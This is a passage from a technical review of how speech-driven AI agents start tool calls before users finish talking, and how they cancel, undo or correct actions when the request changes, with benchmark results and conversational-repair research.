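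For the $20 action, the threshold is so low that the agent would cancel almost every early call. It might as well wait for the user to finish before starting such an action.

The rule works poorly when the agent has misunderstood the request and the user does not correct it. That possibility is part of p, so it makes the agent more likely to cancel. But if its interpretation stays the same, the agent will probably launch the same wrong call again.

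### Results on synthetic speech

Hu and Wang tested the method on synthetic requests involving times, amounts, places and contacts. The main comparison used 1,200 recordings built around possible corrections, with voices and sentence patterns absent from the training recordings. A simulated clock replaced the tools. They measured delays from the moment the user had said the final argument, and only in runs that ended with the right call.

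| Method | Stale execution | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the end of the request | 0.58% | 8.68 s |
| Launch after two agreements | 50.00% | 3.95 s |
| Launch at once, withdraw when new arguments arrive | 50.00% | 3.48 s |
| RASSG without active cancellation | 49.92% | 4.43 s |
| RASSG | 3.15% | 3.68 s |

The last two versions launched their first calls at the same moments, so the drop from 49.92% to 3.15% came from cancelling. Cancelling a call only when new arguments arrived was often too late, but RASSG could cancel after the user said something like "no, wait", before they gave the new value.

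Three different methods of launching early all scored exactly 50.00%, which is probably a ceiling, because the recordings include pairs that sound identical until one speaker makes a correction and the other does not. If half of the recordings contained a correction, those methods failed on all of them, and RASSG still failed on about 6% of them.

Active cancellation also made the agent faster. Cancelling and relaunching an action opened a new cancellation window, so later corrections more often arrived in time to replace the arguments without restarting the work. When the agent could not keep its progress, the mean delay rose from 3.68 to 4.51 seconds, while stale execution hardly changed.

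The method that launched immediately was adapted from Hooper and colleagues' design. Their full design holds back state-changing calls, which in this experiment amounts to waiting for the end of the request. Compared with waiting, RASSG saved five seconds but had a stale rate of 3.15% instead of 0.58%, so the comparison doesn't show that RASSG is safer than holding calls back.

### How many agreements to require

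Requiring more agreements reduces the risk but makes the agent slower. The last column shows when each extra wait is worthwhile, using the same value of 2 cents per second.

| Launch rule, with active cancellation | Stale execution | Mean delay | Better than the row above if a stale execution costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 28.78% | 3.04 s | – |
| Two agreeing outputs | 16.86% | 3.27 s | 4 cents |
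| Three agreeing outputs | 3.15% | 3.68 s | 6 cents |
| Four agreeing outputs | 0.88% | 4.45 s | 68 cents |
| Wait for the end | 0.58% | 8.68 s | $28 |

The third agreement greatly reduced stale execution when the agent could also cancel. Without cancellation, the stale execution rate was still 49.92% with three agreements. The fourth agreement reduced stale execution by only 2.27 percentage points and added 0.77 seconds, so it suits actions where mistakes are more serious.

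The amounts in the last column are rough because the delays exclude unsuccessful runs. They are also too low if real users correct themselves less often than the speakers in these recordings. If corrections were ten times rarer, each extra agreement would prevent about a tenth as many stale executions, and the fourth would be worth the delay only if a stale execution cost more than roughly $7.

### Why the rates stay high on public speech

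Hu and Wang also used the 100 recordings from Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 and 2,145 requests with corrections from Audio2Tool, another public collection. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, turned the transcripts into tool calls.

| Method | Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | Audio2Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the end of the request | 40.00% | 52.73% |
| Launch after two agreements | 65.00% | 62.91% |
| RASSG | 57.00% | 54.65% |

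Most of RASSG's stale executions (70.18% on Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 and 96.47% on Audio2Tool) came from requests that the language model still misinterpreted after hearing them in full. An agent that waited for the end of the request made the same mistakes. Cancelling could not fix them because the agent had no correct call to put in place of the wrong one.

On Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, 70.18% of the 57 stale executions is 40, the same number as for the agent that waited. Starting early therefore added 17 stale executions per 100 requests with RASSG and 25 under two agreements. On Audio2Tool, it added about two with RASSG and ten under two agreements.

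Where the final interpretation was right, stale execution fell from 50.00% with two agreements to 32.14% with RASSG on Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, and from 20.10% to 3.33% on Audio2Tool. On Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, the language model understood only 28 of the 100 requests correctly in the end, and RASSG still let a wrong call through in 9 of those. On natural speech, the evidence for the method is much weaker than the 3.15% suggests.

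The time saved by starting early also varied by benchmark. Compared with waiting, RASSG reduced the mean delay from 23.9 to 11.1 seconds on Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, but only from 9.2 to 8.8 seconds on Audio2Tool. The 0.4 seconds saved on Audio2Tool came with two more stale executions per 100 requests.

### What fixed cancellation windows leave out

In all these experiments, the agent knew how long each tool would take, how long after starting a call it could still cancel it, and what cancelling would cost. None of these varied during a run, and every cancellation took effect 20 milliseconds after the agent requested it.

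Real tools offer much less certainty. Under the Model Context Protocol, cancelling is optional, and a server may ignore the request if the work has finished or cannot be stopped. Network delays can also make the request arrive after the work is complete. The protocol describes cancellation notifications as "fire and forget", so the agent gets no confirmation that the call has stopped.

The protocol also advises the agent's software to ignore any response that arrives after it cancels a request. This is sensible for a search, but a late response to a booking request may be the only message showing that the booking went through, so a developer should record it.

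Deciding at the last moment is risky if the agent doesn't know when that moment is. Suppose the window for cancelling lasts three seconds on average but is equally likely to be any length between two and four. A cancellation that arrives after 2.9 seconds will be too late 45% of the time. To be safe, it must arrive within two seconds, which gives the agent 0.9 seconds less speech to judge from. In the flight example, 0.9 seconds is the time between "no, wait" and "to Milan".

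RASSG benefits from cancelling a call and launching it again, but an airline, for example, may limit how often an agent can hold and release a seat. A more realistic test would vary the windows at random, let some cancellations fail, and limit repeated calls.

### When the agent doesn't know what happened

If an agent gets no reply to a cancellation, it may not know whether it has a booking to Rome. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem, in which a tool makes a change but its confirmation gets lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.54% of runs when this fault was absent, but on tasks they could otherwise complete, they recovered from it only 46.72% of the time. When the software simply retried, 53.33% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

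A server can prevent duplicate actions if each call includes an *idempotency key*, a code that identifies repeats of the same request. In tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovery was 33.20% when only some tools checked the keys. When all of them did, recovery rose to 97.24% and the duplicates disappeared.

The key stops a repeated call from running twice, but it doesn't stop a corrected call from running after the original. UndoBench calculates the key partly from the call's arguments, so bookings to Rome and Milan would have different keys and the server would accept both. The agent should therefore check whether the Rome booking exists before it books Milan. On four of the tasks, checking before trying again raised recovery from 43% to 75% when the first call had finished. When the first call had stopped halfway, recovery rose only from 0% to 26%, because the agent often couldn't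 see or repair the unfinished work.

### Compensating for a finished action

Once a booking has gone through, the agent can only compensate for it. pub.dev's *LiveServerToolCallCancellation class*, documentation for Google's live voice sessions, describes undoing a call's effects separately from cancelling the call. When a user interrupts, the app receives a list of calls to cancel, and it may try to undo any side effects they have already had.

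Compensation comes from database research, where, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, designers split a long transaction into smaller ones and gave each an operation that could undo its effects. The paper warns that letting a language model choose this operation and its arguments can introduce new errors. An agent might cancel the wrong booking, for example, so developers should specify in advance how to undo each action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the compensating call still needs its own permissions and can fail.

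The agent also has to decide how much to undo. In Zhai and colleagues' method, the agent finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new request and resumes from the point just before it. They tested this with simulated tools and revisions that always contradicted something the agent had already done. A separate model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the revision | Quality | Earlier steps thrown away |
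|---|---|---|
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Returning to the earliest conflict worked about as well as restarting and threw away far less work, but it used more language model tokens, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000 for restarting. Both methods did worse than an agent that knew the final request from the start.

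This method can also undo too much, because it reverses every later action, including those unrelated to the conflict. If the agent booked a flight to Rome and then a dentist's appointment at home, it would cancel both. Chowdhury's record of what each step depends on would help the agent keep the appointment.

Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with files, databases and the version-control program Git. When an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it, restoring the saved original erased both edits in all eight tests. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have passed. In Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest change removed a colleague's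 newer one and left the agent's in place.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose problems, so the results don't show how often undoing fails in practice. They do suggest a safer procedure, in which the agent saves the original before acting and restores it only if nobody has changed anything since. If somebody has made changes, the agent can try to remove only its own edit. This worked when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both were on the same line, the software left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

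## Keeping outdated interpretations out of the final answer

An agent that has cancelled its search for flights to Rome can still give the user an answer about Rome. The language model writes the answer from the text in its context, which may still include the search results or an earlier note such as "The user wants to fly to Rome on June 1". Unless the software removes or marks that text, nothing shows that it is outdated.

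*Heartbeat Thinking*, published in October 2026, describes a mistake of this kind. A user wanted a coffee maker, and the agent put one for $99.99 in the cart before hearing the full budget of $50. It then searched again, found one for $40, and told the user it had added the cheaper one, but gave the cart total as $99.99. The second search was correct but did not remove the first product from the cart, and the answer mixed details from both.

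### A separate model for the answer

*Heartbeat Thinking* divides the work between two language models, a Thinker and a Responder. While the user talks, the software starts a new run of the Thinker every half second, with at most two runs at a time. Each run receives the latest transcript and a shared record of earlier notes, tool calls and results. It can write a note, call tools or do nothing. New speech does not interrupt a run already in progress, so the Thinker can finish writing a long tool call. A later run can then build on the result, for example by checking the seats on a flight that an earlier run found.

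When the user stops speaking, the software cancels all unfinished runs and calls. The Responder receives the complete request and everything in the record at that moment. Its instructions give the final request priority over earlier interpretations and state that the Thinker's notes are neither commands nor proof that anything has happened. The Responder should reuse a result if the tool and all the arguments match what the final request needs. It makes any missing calls itself, including those that were still running when the user finished.

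If the unfinished call was a booking, repeating it could produce a duplicate. The coffee maker example also shows that the Thinker could make changes before the user had finished the request. Holding state-changing calls until the request was complete would have prevented this.

### Correct calls with wrong answers

The developers tested the design on Full-Duplex-Bench-v3. In 70.6% of the recordings in which users explicitly revised their request, the agent made a corrected call before the user had finished. That percentage is consistent with 12 of the benchmark's 17 self-corrections. The measure counts only corrections that follow an outdated call, so in each case the agent had already acted on the old request. The benchmark's original scoring would fail a recording for such a call. The success score for Heartbeat penalises only wrong calls by the Responder, not those by the Thinker.

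In four of the 100 recordings, the agent made a call with the right arguments but still based its answer on wrong or outdated results. The agent failed on 35 recordings in total with its main Responder, so outdated results can explain only a small part of its failures.

The developers also tested three open-source frameworks that wait for the user to finish: Hugging Face's Speech-to-Speech, LiveKit and Pipecat. The "Windowed" design starts before the user finishes and discards any output that isn't ready by the end of a fixed window. The table shows the percentage of recordings each system passed with each of three models as the Responder.

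| Responder | Heartbeat | Windowed | Speech-to-Speech | LiveKit | Pipecat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65 | 57 | 75 | 67 | 63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 61 | 62 | 68 | 75 | 43 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 59 | 57 | 62 | 55 | 60 |

Heartbeat did worse than Speech-to-Speech with every Responder, though with 100 recordings the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The systems that wait differ greatly even when they use the same language model, so the rest of the system also has a large effect on performance.

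The gain in speed is clearer. Heartbeat took a mean of 4.39 seconds to reach its final response, compared with 6.90 for the windowed design and 8.08 to 8.52 for the systems that waited. The windowed design is the Heartbeat developers' imitation of an earlier system, SHANKS. It follows Heartbeat's half-second schedule, whereas SHANKS normally allows four seconds for each round of thinking, so the imitation may lose more work than SHANKS would.

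Compared with Speech-to-Speech, Heartbeat saved four seconds. At 2 cents per second, that is worth 8 cents. If the price is ten more failures per 100 requests, as in the first row, the trade pays only when a failed request costs the user less than 80 cents. (The developers switched off the models' extended reasoning for the timing runs, so these may not match the runs behind the success scores exactly.)

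Reusing more early work did not improve answers on AudioCRAG, a set of spoken factual questions. Heartbeat answered from early results without searching again in 62% of cases, compared with 20% for the windowed design. But Heartbeat got 55.5% of the answers right, compared with 57.2% for the windowed design and 56.5% to 59.5% for the systems that waited. It also left 16.8% of the questions unanswered, while the waiting systems left 12% to 13%. Perhaps the Responder sometimes used an early result that had too little information when a new search would have found the answer.

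### How SHANKS and Stream RAG discard early results

*SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reasons while the user is still speaking. Every four seconds, it receives the latest piece of speech and writes private reasoning or tool calls. If it has not finished when the next piece arrives, the software cuts it off. Everything it has written stays in its context, including unfinished thoughts and failed calls.

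They tested this on 500 travel requests in synthetic speech, each needing about five tool calls. The model completed 56.9% of the necessary calls before the user had finished, but this came at a high price:

| Method | Requests completed | Tokens written after the user finished |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the full request | 63.2% | 313 |
| Think while listening | 35.2% | 54 |
| Keep successful early calls, then process the full request | 62.3% | 117 |

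Chiang and colleagues found that the model seldom retried a call that had failed. The third method solves this by giving a model trained on full requests the complete speech and the successful early calls with their results, leaving out the failed calls. Their model generates about 80 tokens per second, so this step adds about 0.8 seconds compared with thinking only while listening, but the method still saves about 2.5 seconds compared with waiting for the user to finish.

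However, the test made it unusually easy to tell which calls to keep, because GPT-4o compared each call with the reference answers and a wrong call returned an error message. A real flight search for the wrong city returns a normal list of flights, so a live system could still discard calls that fail for technical reasons but would need another way to recognise outdated ones.

*Stream RAG* (Arora, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks its early searches against the finished question. The system answers spoken questions by searching the web and a database of facts. The first of its two versions sends a new query at regular intervals while the user speaks, then forms a final query from the whole question. It uses an early search only if the final query finds the same top five web pages, or the same entries in the database. This still saves time because most of the delay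 comes from splitting web pages into passages and ranking them, which the early search has already begun.

In the flight example, this check would reject the search for Rome because the final search returns different flights. There is no need to work out which early results "no, wait" affects. However, the final query must be right, and the check works only for calls that the agent can safely repeat.

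In the second version, the model decides when it has heard something new enough to justify a query. Each new query stops the previous one, and the system answers from the latest results without comparing them with anything. This version saved 20.7% of the time spent on tools, about 0.7 seconds, compared with 10.7% for the first. But this approach works only if the model detects that its last query was wrong. When a user asked who founded Rare Beauty, the model misheard the beginning and searched for the founder of Red Bull. It then decided that it needed no further query, so the correct search never ran.

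Arora and colleagues traced this to the training examples, in which the previous query was always correct. They replaced it with a wrong one in 10% of the examples and trained the model to respond with the right query. Accuracy on written answers rose from 36.5% to 39.8%, about the same as the original model's 39.6% when it waited for the whole question. A model can therefore learn to correct its earlier work if its training examples include mistakes.

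The designs differ in what reaches the final answer:

| Design | Early work that reaches the final answer | How an outdated interpretation can survive |
|---|---|---|
| SHANKS | All of it | The model builds on its earlier reasoning |
| SHANKS with a fresh reading | Successful calls and their results | A search for the wrong city succeeds |
| Stream RAG, regular queries | Results that the final query also finds | The final query is itself wrong |
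| Stream RAG, model decides | Results of the latest query | The model sends no new query after a correction |
| Heartbeat | All completed notes and results | The Responder uses the wrong ones |

### Requests revealed in pieces

Written conversations provide larger tests of how early answers affect later ones. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, calling tools and solving maths problems. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he can make in an hour, how many he needs, and how quickly they melt.

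All 15 models did worse when they received the instruction one piece at a time than when they received it all at once, with an average drop of 39%. On the tool-calling task, which is closest to the work of a voice agent, GPT-4o fell from 96.1% to 65.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 95.4% to 33.3%. The new wording explains little of the drop, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces together as a list.

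The models also became much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). The good runs' score fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. This makes sense if the result depends heavily on an early guess. They found that models often proposed a full solution before they had the necessary information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that solution.

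Splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A voice agent does the same when it mistakes a pause for the end of the request, leaving half in one turn and half in the next.

The most relevant experiment for an agent with outdated notes repeated all the pieces in one last message. The models then had the complete request in front of them, but their earlier attempts were still in the conversation. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

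| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces at once, in a new conversation | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Repeating the request recovered only about half of the loss. The rest of the loss apparently came from what was already in the conversation. Instructing a model to rely on the final request, as Heartbeat does with its Responder, may therefore not be enough if the old interpretation is still in the model's context.

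Some requests can arrive in pieces without causing trouble. In a translation task where each message added two more sentences, the models did about as well as when they received the whole text at once. Laban and Hayashi suggest that models get lost when a new detail changes the entire solution. By that standard, adding "and check the weather there" after a flight search is fairly safe, but changing the destination with "no, wait, to Milan" is not.

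### Were the simulated users too passive?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that a provisional answer is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, because developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. In their view, the trouble arises because the simulated users supply the next detail without ever objecting to a wrong assumption, and the model treats this as a sign that its answer so far was acceptable. A real user who saw a solution for the wrong number of snowballs would probably point out the mistake.

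The objection is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it with users who correct the model. They also argue that the conversation lacks information the model needs, which is true only of the early turns. The user had revealed all of it by the last turn, and the models still failed.

The objection is also weaker for an agent that prepares silently. If the agent mishears the city and privately notes "Rome", the user does not see the note and so cannot correct it. They go on to give the date, much as the simulated users do.

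The reply includes results for newer models. Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks but revealed the pieces in a logical order. They also tested a remedy in which a second model rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request, and the assistant receives only that request.

| Model | Whole request | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
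| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The first figure for GPT-5.2 is the mean of its four task scores. The paper gives an average of 92.7%, which does not match them.)

GPT-5.2's score dropped more than that of the older, smaller GPT-4o mini, so greater ability did not prevent the loss. DeepSeek's model, which reasons at length before it answers, also lost about a third of its score. These results do not cover the stronger models released since.

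Rewriting recovered 20 to 24 percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a better understanding of what the user meant, and their rewriting model did follow rules learned from earlier failures. But one of those rules was to collect details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's, so the assistant started without its earlier replies in context. That may account for much of the gain. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, GPT-4o mini scored 84.4% on the same four tasks when given just a list of the user's messages in a new conversation, compared with 73.9% with rewriting. The two experiments differ in their details, but the simple list is worth trying before adding a model to interpret the messages.

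Storing facts from the conversation helped little. A memory system that retrieved relevant details raised GPT-4o mini's score from 53.6% to 56.5%, and a summary raised it to 54.7%. Adding correct information to the context apparently helps much less than removing incorrect information.

### When revisions help

Most of the detailed research on revision concerns smaller models that label each word of a sentence, for example as part of a city name or a date. An agent needs such labels to fill in the arguments of a tool call. The simplest way to keep them up to date is to relabel the whole sentence after every new word, which is called restart-incremental processing. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2023), in *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions*, found that this changed an earlier label at only 8% to 21% of the steps, depending on the task. At the other steps, it only added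 a label for the new word.

In *TAPIR*, Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen (2023) trained a system to decide when to recheck its labels for earlier words. A fast network labels each new word, and a second component estimates whether that word makes the earlier labels doubtful. If it does, a slower network labels the whole sentence again. In one request for the film "The Woods Have Eyes", the system first labelled "woods" as an actor's name. After receiving "have", it changed the label to part of a title, and one word later it extended the title to "eyes".

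No dataset marks where a listener should reconsider. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore ran another model on longer and longer beginnings of each training sentence and noted when its earlier labels changed. They trained their model, TAPIR, to revise at those points. TAPIR processed about 4.5 times as many sentences per second as a system that started over at every word, but its final scores were roughly one to four points lower.

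Some of its revisions made the labels worse. On the task of finding details in spoken commands, 74.9% of revisions brought the labels closer to the system's final output, 16.6% moved them further away, and the rest made no difference. On the other two tasks, 82% and 87% were improvements. An agent that cancels a search as soon as the system revises a label will therefore sometimes cancel a correct search. Madureira and colleagues argue that a good system should leave correct labels alone and revise wrong ones as early as it can, but they do not penalise a guess that was reasonable given the words so far.

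About 20% of the revisions on spoken commands came at the last word, so an agent could not rely on the details until the end. TAPIR was not required to check everything once the sentence was complete, and Kahardipraja and colleagues note that requiring this would raise its final accuracy to that of the slower method. An agent could likewise revise selectively during the request and reread all of it at the endpoint.

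### Misreadings that linger in people

People also revise their interpretation of a sentence as they go. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", a reader may at first think the professor noticed the grant, and has to reconsider at "gained". Linguists call this a *garden-path sentence*.

Readers who correct a misreading sometimes keep part of it. In 2001, Christianson and colleagues reported experiments with sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed". Readers generally understood that the baby spit up, but many also said that Anna had dressed the baby, which was their first reading and is not what the sentence means.

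The coffee maker error has the same pattern, with the right product but the wrong total, although the causes may be quite different in people and language models. This pattern is a reason to check more than the corrected detail when testing an agent. An agent that has changed "Rome" to "Milan" might still give the price, travel time or weather for Rome.

### Starting from the full request

When the user finishes, an agent can add the correction to what it has already written or start again from the full request. The effect of starting again depends on the kind of model. *When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024) compares models that read in both directions with *causal* models, which include most of today's large language models. When a two-way model reads a longer version of a sentence, it can change its internal representation of every earlier word. For example,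 adding "bee" to "This is the honey" changes how the model represents "honey".

A causal model computes its representation of each word from that word and the ones before it, so later words can't change it. Rerunning the model on the same text therefore produces the same representations of the early words. The model can still answer about Milan if it has read only "to Rome, no, Milan". But if the context also includes three notes about Rome and a list of flights there, a second run processes the notes and the list again.

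For such a model, starting again is useful mainly because the software can change what the model reads. The software should keep all of the user's words, including "Rome" and "no, wait", since they are needed to understand the correction, but it can remove the agent's notes. Rereading a request of twenty or thirty words takes little time. The searches were the slow part of the early work, and the software can keep any results that still apply.

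In the flight example, the software might sort the record like this before the model writes its answer:

| Item in the record | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The user's complete request | Keep |
| A note that the user wants to go to Rome | Remove |
| The user's home airport | Keep |
| Flights to Rome on June 1 | Remove |
| Flights to Milan on June 1 | Remove |
| Flights to Milan on June 3 | Keep |
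| A seat the agent has reserved on a flight to Rome | Keep, marked as a reservation to release |

Ordinary software can keep most outdated interpretations out of the final answer by comparing each call's arguments with those the final request requires. This check depends on a correct reading of the final request, so it would miss a city name that the speech recogniser got wrong throughout.

The last row needs different treatment because it records an action the agent still has to undo. Similarly, if the software had removed the first coffee maker from the record, the agent would have had no reason to take it out of the cart.

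## Speaking early and correcting mistakes the user has noticed

Software can delete an outdated note about Rome before the model writes its answer, but it can't take back the sentence "I found a flight to Rome" once the user has heard it, or anything the user has seen, such as a city lighting up on a screen. *System repair* is what the agent says or does to correct its own mistake once the user could have noticed it.

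Kennington and colleagues describe a user telling a robot to "move the green box to the left", but the speech recogniser first transcribes "green" as "gray". The robot heads towards the grey box and starts to say that it is on its way to move the box. If the recogniser switches to "green" before the robot says the colour, the robot can say "green" and the user will hear no mistake, but the user may already have seen it go the wrong way.

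An agent usually doesn't need to correct a mistaken search for Rome that the user never saw, and mentioning it would only confuse them. It does need to correct a hidden booking, even if it never spoke about Rome, because the user may later find an email or a charge.

### How people repair misunderstandings

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, studied recordings of everyday conversation. They found that speakers correct themselves far more often than other people correct them. Speakers start these repairs in three places:

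- During the same turn, as in "to Rome, no, Milan".
- Just after the turn could have ended. One speaker mentions people who had left "this year", then adds "I mean this quarter".
- After the other person has replied.

Listeners can also start a repair, usually in their next turn. They may say "Huh?", repeat part of the sentence with a question word ("To a where?"), or offer an interpretation ("You mean...?"). These repairs generally take longer because the original speaker still has to respond. An agent that missed only the city can shorten the exchange by asking "A flight to where?", which shows the user that it understood the rest.

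When an agent has misunderstood, the repair that matters most is the one that comes after its reply. In one recording, a woman asks which ones are closed and which are open, and the other person starts pointing some out. She replies, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." She could not have known that her question was unclear until she heard the answer. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, argues that conversation depends on this process. Each reply shows how the listener understood the previous turn, so the first speaker can notice a misunderstanding and repair it. Conversation analysts call this *third position repair*. According to *Third Turn Repair*, it is the most common kind of repair that begins after the other person's turn.

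A user can correct an agent in this way only if its reply shows what it understood. "Looking for flights to Milan on June third" gives the user a city and a date to check, whereas the agent could say "Okay, I'm on it" about a flight to any city.

### Confirming a request in short pieces

NUMBERS, the number-dictation system, gives users many chances to notice a mistake. Skantze and Schlangen (2009), in *Incremental Dialogue Processing in a Micro-Domain*, modelled it on eight pairs of people who dictated numbers to each other over headsets, with random noise added so that the listeners would need to check what they had heard. The speakers gave a few digits at a time, and after each group the listener acknowledged it, asked about it, corrected it or said nothing.

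NUMBERS works similarly. After "two five three" it says "okay". After "one forty, five" it asks whether the user means one, then forty, then five. Once the user has finished, it reads the number back in the same groups. If it says "six six four", the user can answer "no, six eight four", and it repeats the corrected group before continuing.

To respond quickly, the system has to distinguish the end of a group from the end of the whole number. Speakers tended to raise their pitch at the end of a group and lower it at the end of the number. A simple rule based on pitch classified 81.2% of the endings correctly, compared with 50.9% for always guessing the more common kind. The system replies at once after a rising pitch but waits a little longer after a falling one, in case more digits follow.

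The system also records which words it has spoken. If the user says "yeah" during the read-back, it pauses, uses the timing to identify which group the user accepted, and carries on from there. Without such a record, a system could take "no" as rejecting something it had planned to say but hadn't said yet.

Short groups also reduce the work of correcting an error. Suppose a recogniser gets each digit wrong 5% of the time, and the user must repeat the whole number if any digit is wrong. A nine-digit number gets through without an error 63% of the time, so the user dictates about 14 digits on average. If the user has to repeat only the wrong group of three, the average falls to 10.5. (These figures are invented and leave out the time that the extra confirmations take.)

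Eight people tested NUMBERS against a version that took the whole number at once and then asked whether it was correct. Each person dictated eight numbers to each version, 128 in all, and the two versions did not differ significantly in how many were completed. Skantze and Schlangen attribute this to the recogniser's very small vocabulary, which made errors less likely in both versions.

Participants could each give one or two points to their favourite version, and NUMBERS received nine points to the other version's one. When the dictation succeeded, they also rated NUMBERS as more human-like, with an average of 5.2 out of 6 compared with 4.5 for the other version. Their ratings of how responsive each version was and how well it understood them did not differ significantly. The test therefore provides some evidence that people like confirming a request in short pieces, but none that this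 leads to fewer errors.

### Changing a sentence halfway through

If a request changes while the agent is speaking, the repair depends on how much the user has heard. *Towards Incremental Speech Generation in Dialogue Systems* (Skantze and Hjalmarsson, 2010) borrows a distinction from research on human speech between *silent* (or covert) self-corrections, which change only words the speaker has not yet said, and *spoken* (or overt) ones, which correct words the listener has already heard, usually with "sorry" or "I mean".

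Their system builds a reply from short segments and can change course between two segments or in the middle of one. Suppose an agent plans to say "I found a flight" and then "to Rome on June first", but the request changes to Milan on June third:

| Already spoken | What the user hears in full | Kind of self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| "I found a flight" | "I found a flight to Milan on June third" | Silent, between segments |
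| "I found a flight to" | "I found a flight to Milan on June third" | Silent, inside a segment |
| "I found a flight to Rome" | "I found a flight to Rome, sorry, to Milan on June third" | Spoken, inside a segment |
| "I found a flight to Rome on June first" | "I found a flight to Rome on June first. Sorry, to Milan on June third" | Spoken, between segments |

The system compares what it has said with the new plan and corrects itself silently if it can. For an agent with tools, the words already spoken must also be true. If the search for Milan has not returned anything, "I found a flight" is a mistake even though the sentence could continue with "to Milan".

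Some openings, such as "eh" or "let's see", rarely need correcting because they commit the speaker to nothing. In earlier recordings of people bargaining over used goods, about 40% of turns began with a stock phrase or a filled pause. The system uses these openings to gain time.

Skantze and Hjalmarsson tested the system in a game for learners of Swedish, in which it played a shopkeeper at a flea market. Instead of a speech recogniser, a hidden person typed what the customer said. One version started speaking while the person was still typing, and the other waited for the finished text. When one customer offered ten crowns, the version that spoke early said "let's say", as if to name a price, then switched to "or, I mean, that is way too little".

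The early version began its replies after 0.58 seconds on average, compared with 2.84 seconds for the other. But it finished them only 0.64 seconds sooner, because its replies were longer. The ten participants rated it more polite, more efficient and better at indicating when to speak, but showed no significant overall preference for it. The experiment compared two whole systems, so we can't tell from it how people felt about the spoken corrections.

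A system also has to decide how far back in the sentence to go. In *Learning to generate and corr- uh I mean repair language in real-time*, Eshghi and Ashrafzadeh (2023) built a generator that chooses each word by checking it against the intended meaning. If the intended meaning changes and no next word fits, the generator goes back one word at a time until the remaining words fit the new meaning. After "I found a flight to Rome", it would go back to "to" and continue with "Milan". It doesn't need to go back if the change only adds a detail, as in "I go to Paris... from London".

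The generator produced a correct repair in 85% of cases by automatic scoring, although nobody had trained it to make repairs. In a small evaluation, people also found its repairs natural and grammatical. These results show that a system can make such repairs, but not that the repairs help a user complete a task.

The generator marks the abandoned words as repaired but keeps them in its record, because the user has heard them and might well refer back to them, for example by asking, "How much was the one to Rome?"

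### Taking back something the user has seen

Buß and Schlangen (2011), in *DIUM*, consider three ways to handle an action that the system has already shown and now needs to take back. The system could wait until its guesses are stable before acting, but it might then be slower than one that waits for silence. It could undo the action without comment, as their earlier system did when it highlighted the wrong area of a screen. But the user may have noticed, and a system with no record of the action can't make sense of a question about it. They therefore chose the third option, which is to record the conflict and let the system decide whether to mention it.

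In one example, the recogniser of a travel system outputs "from Hamburg", and the system highlights Hamburg on the screen. The recogniser then revokes "Hamburg". The dialogue manager checks whether any visible action depended on that word, finds the highlight and adds an "undo" to its plan. The highlight disappears at once, and the system says "sorry about that" on its next turn.

Buß and Schlangen got the design working for travel information and a puzzle task, but they did not test it with users. They leave open how best to word the repair. "Sorry about that" may be enough when a highlight has just vanished in front of the user, but over the telephone it wouldn't tell the user what had gone wrong. Buß, Baumann and Schlangen describe an earlier system in *Collaborating on Utterances with a Spoken Dialogue System*. People who overheard conversations with it judged it more human-like and reactive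 than a non-incremental one. That system could not make this kind of repair, so the result doesn't show that the repairs help.

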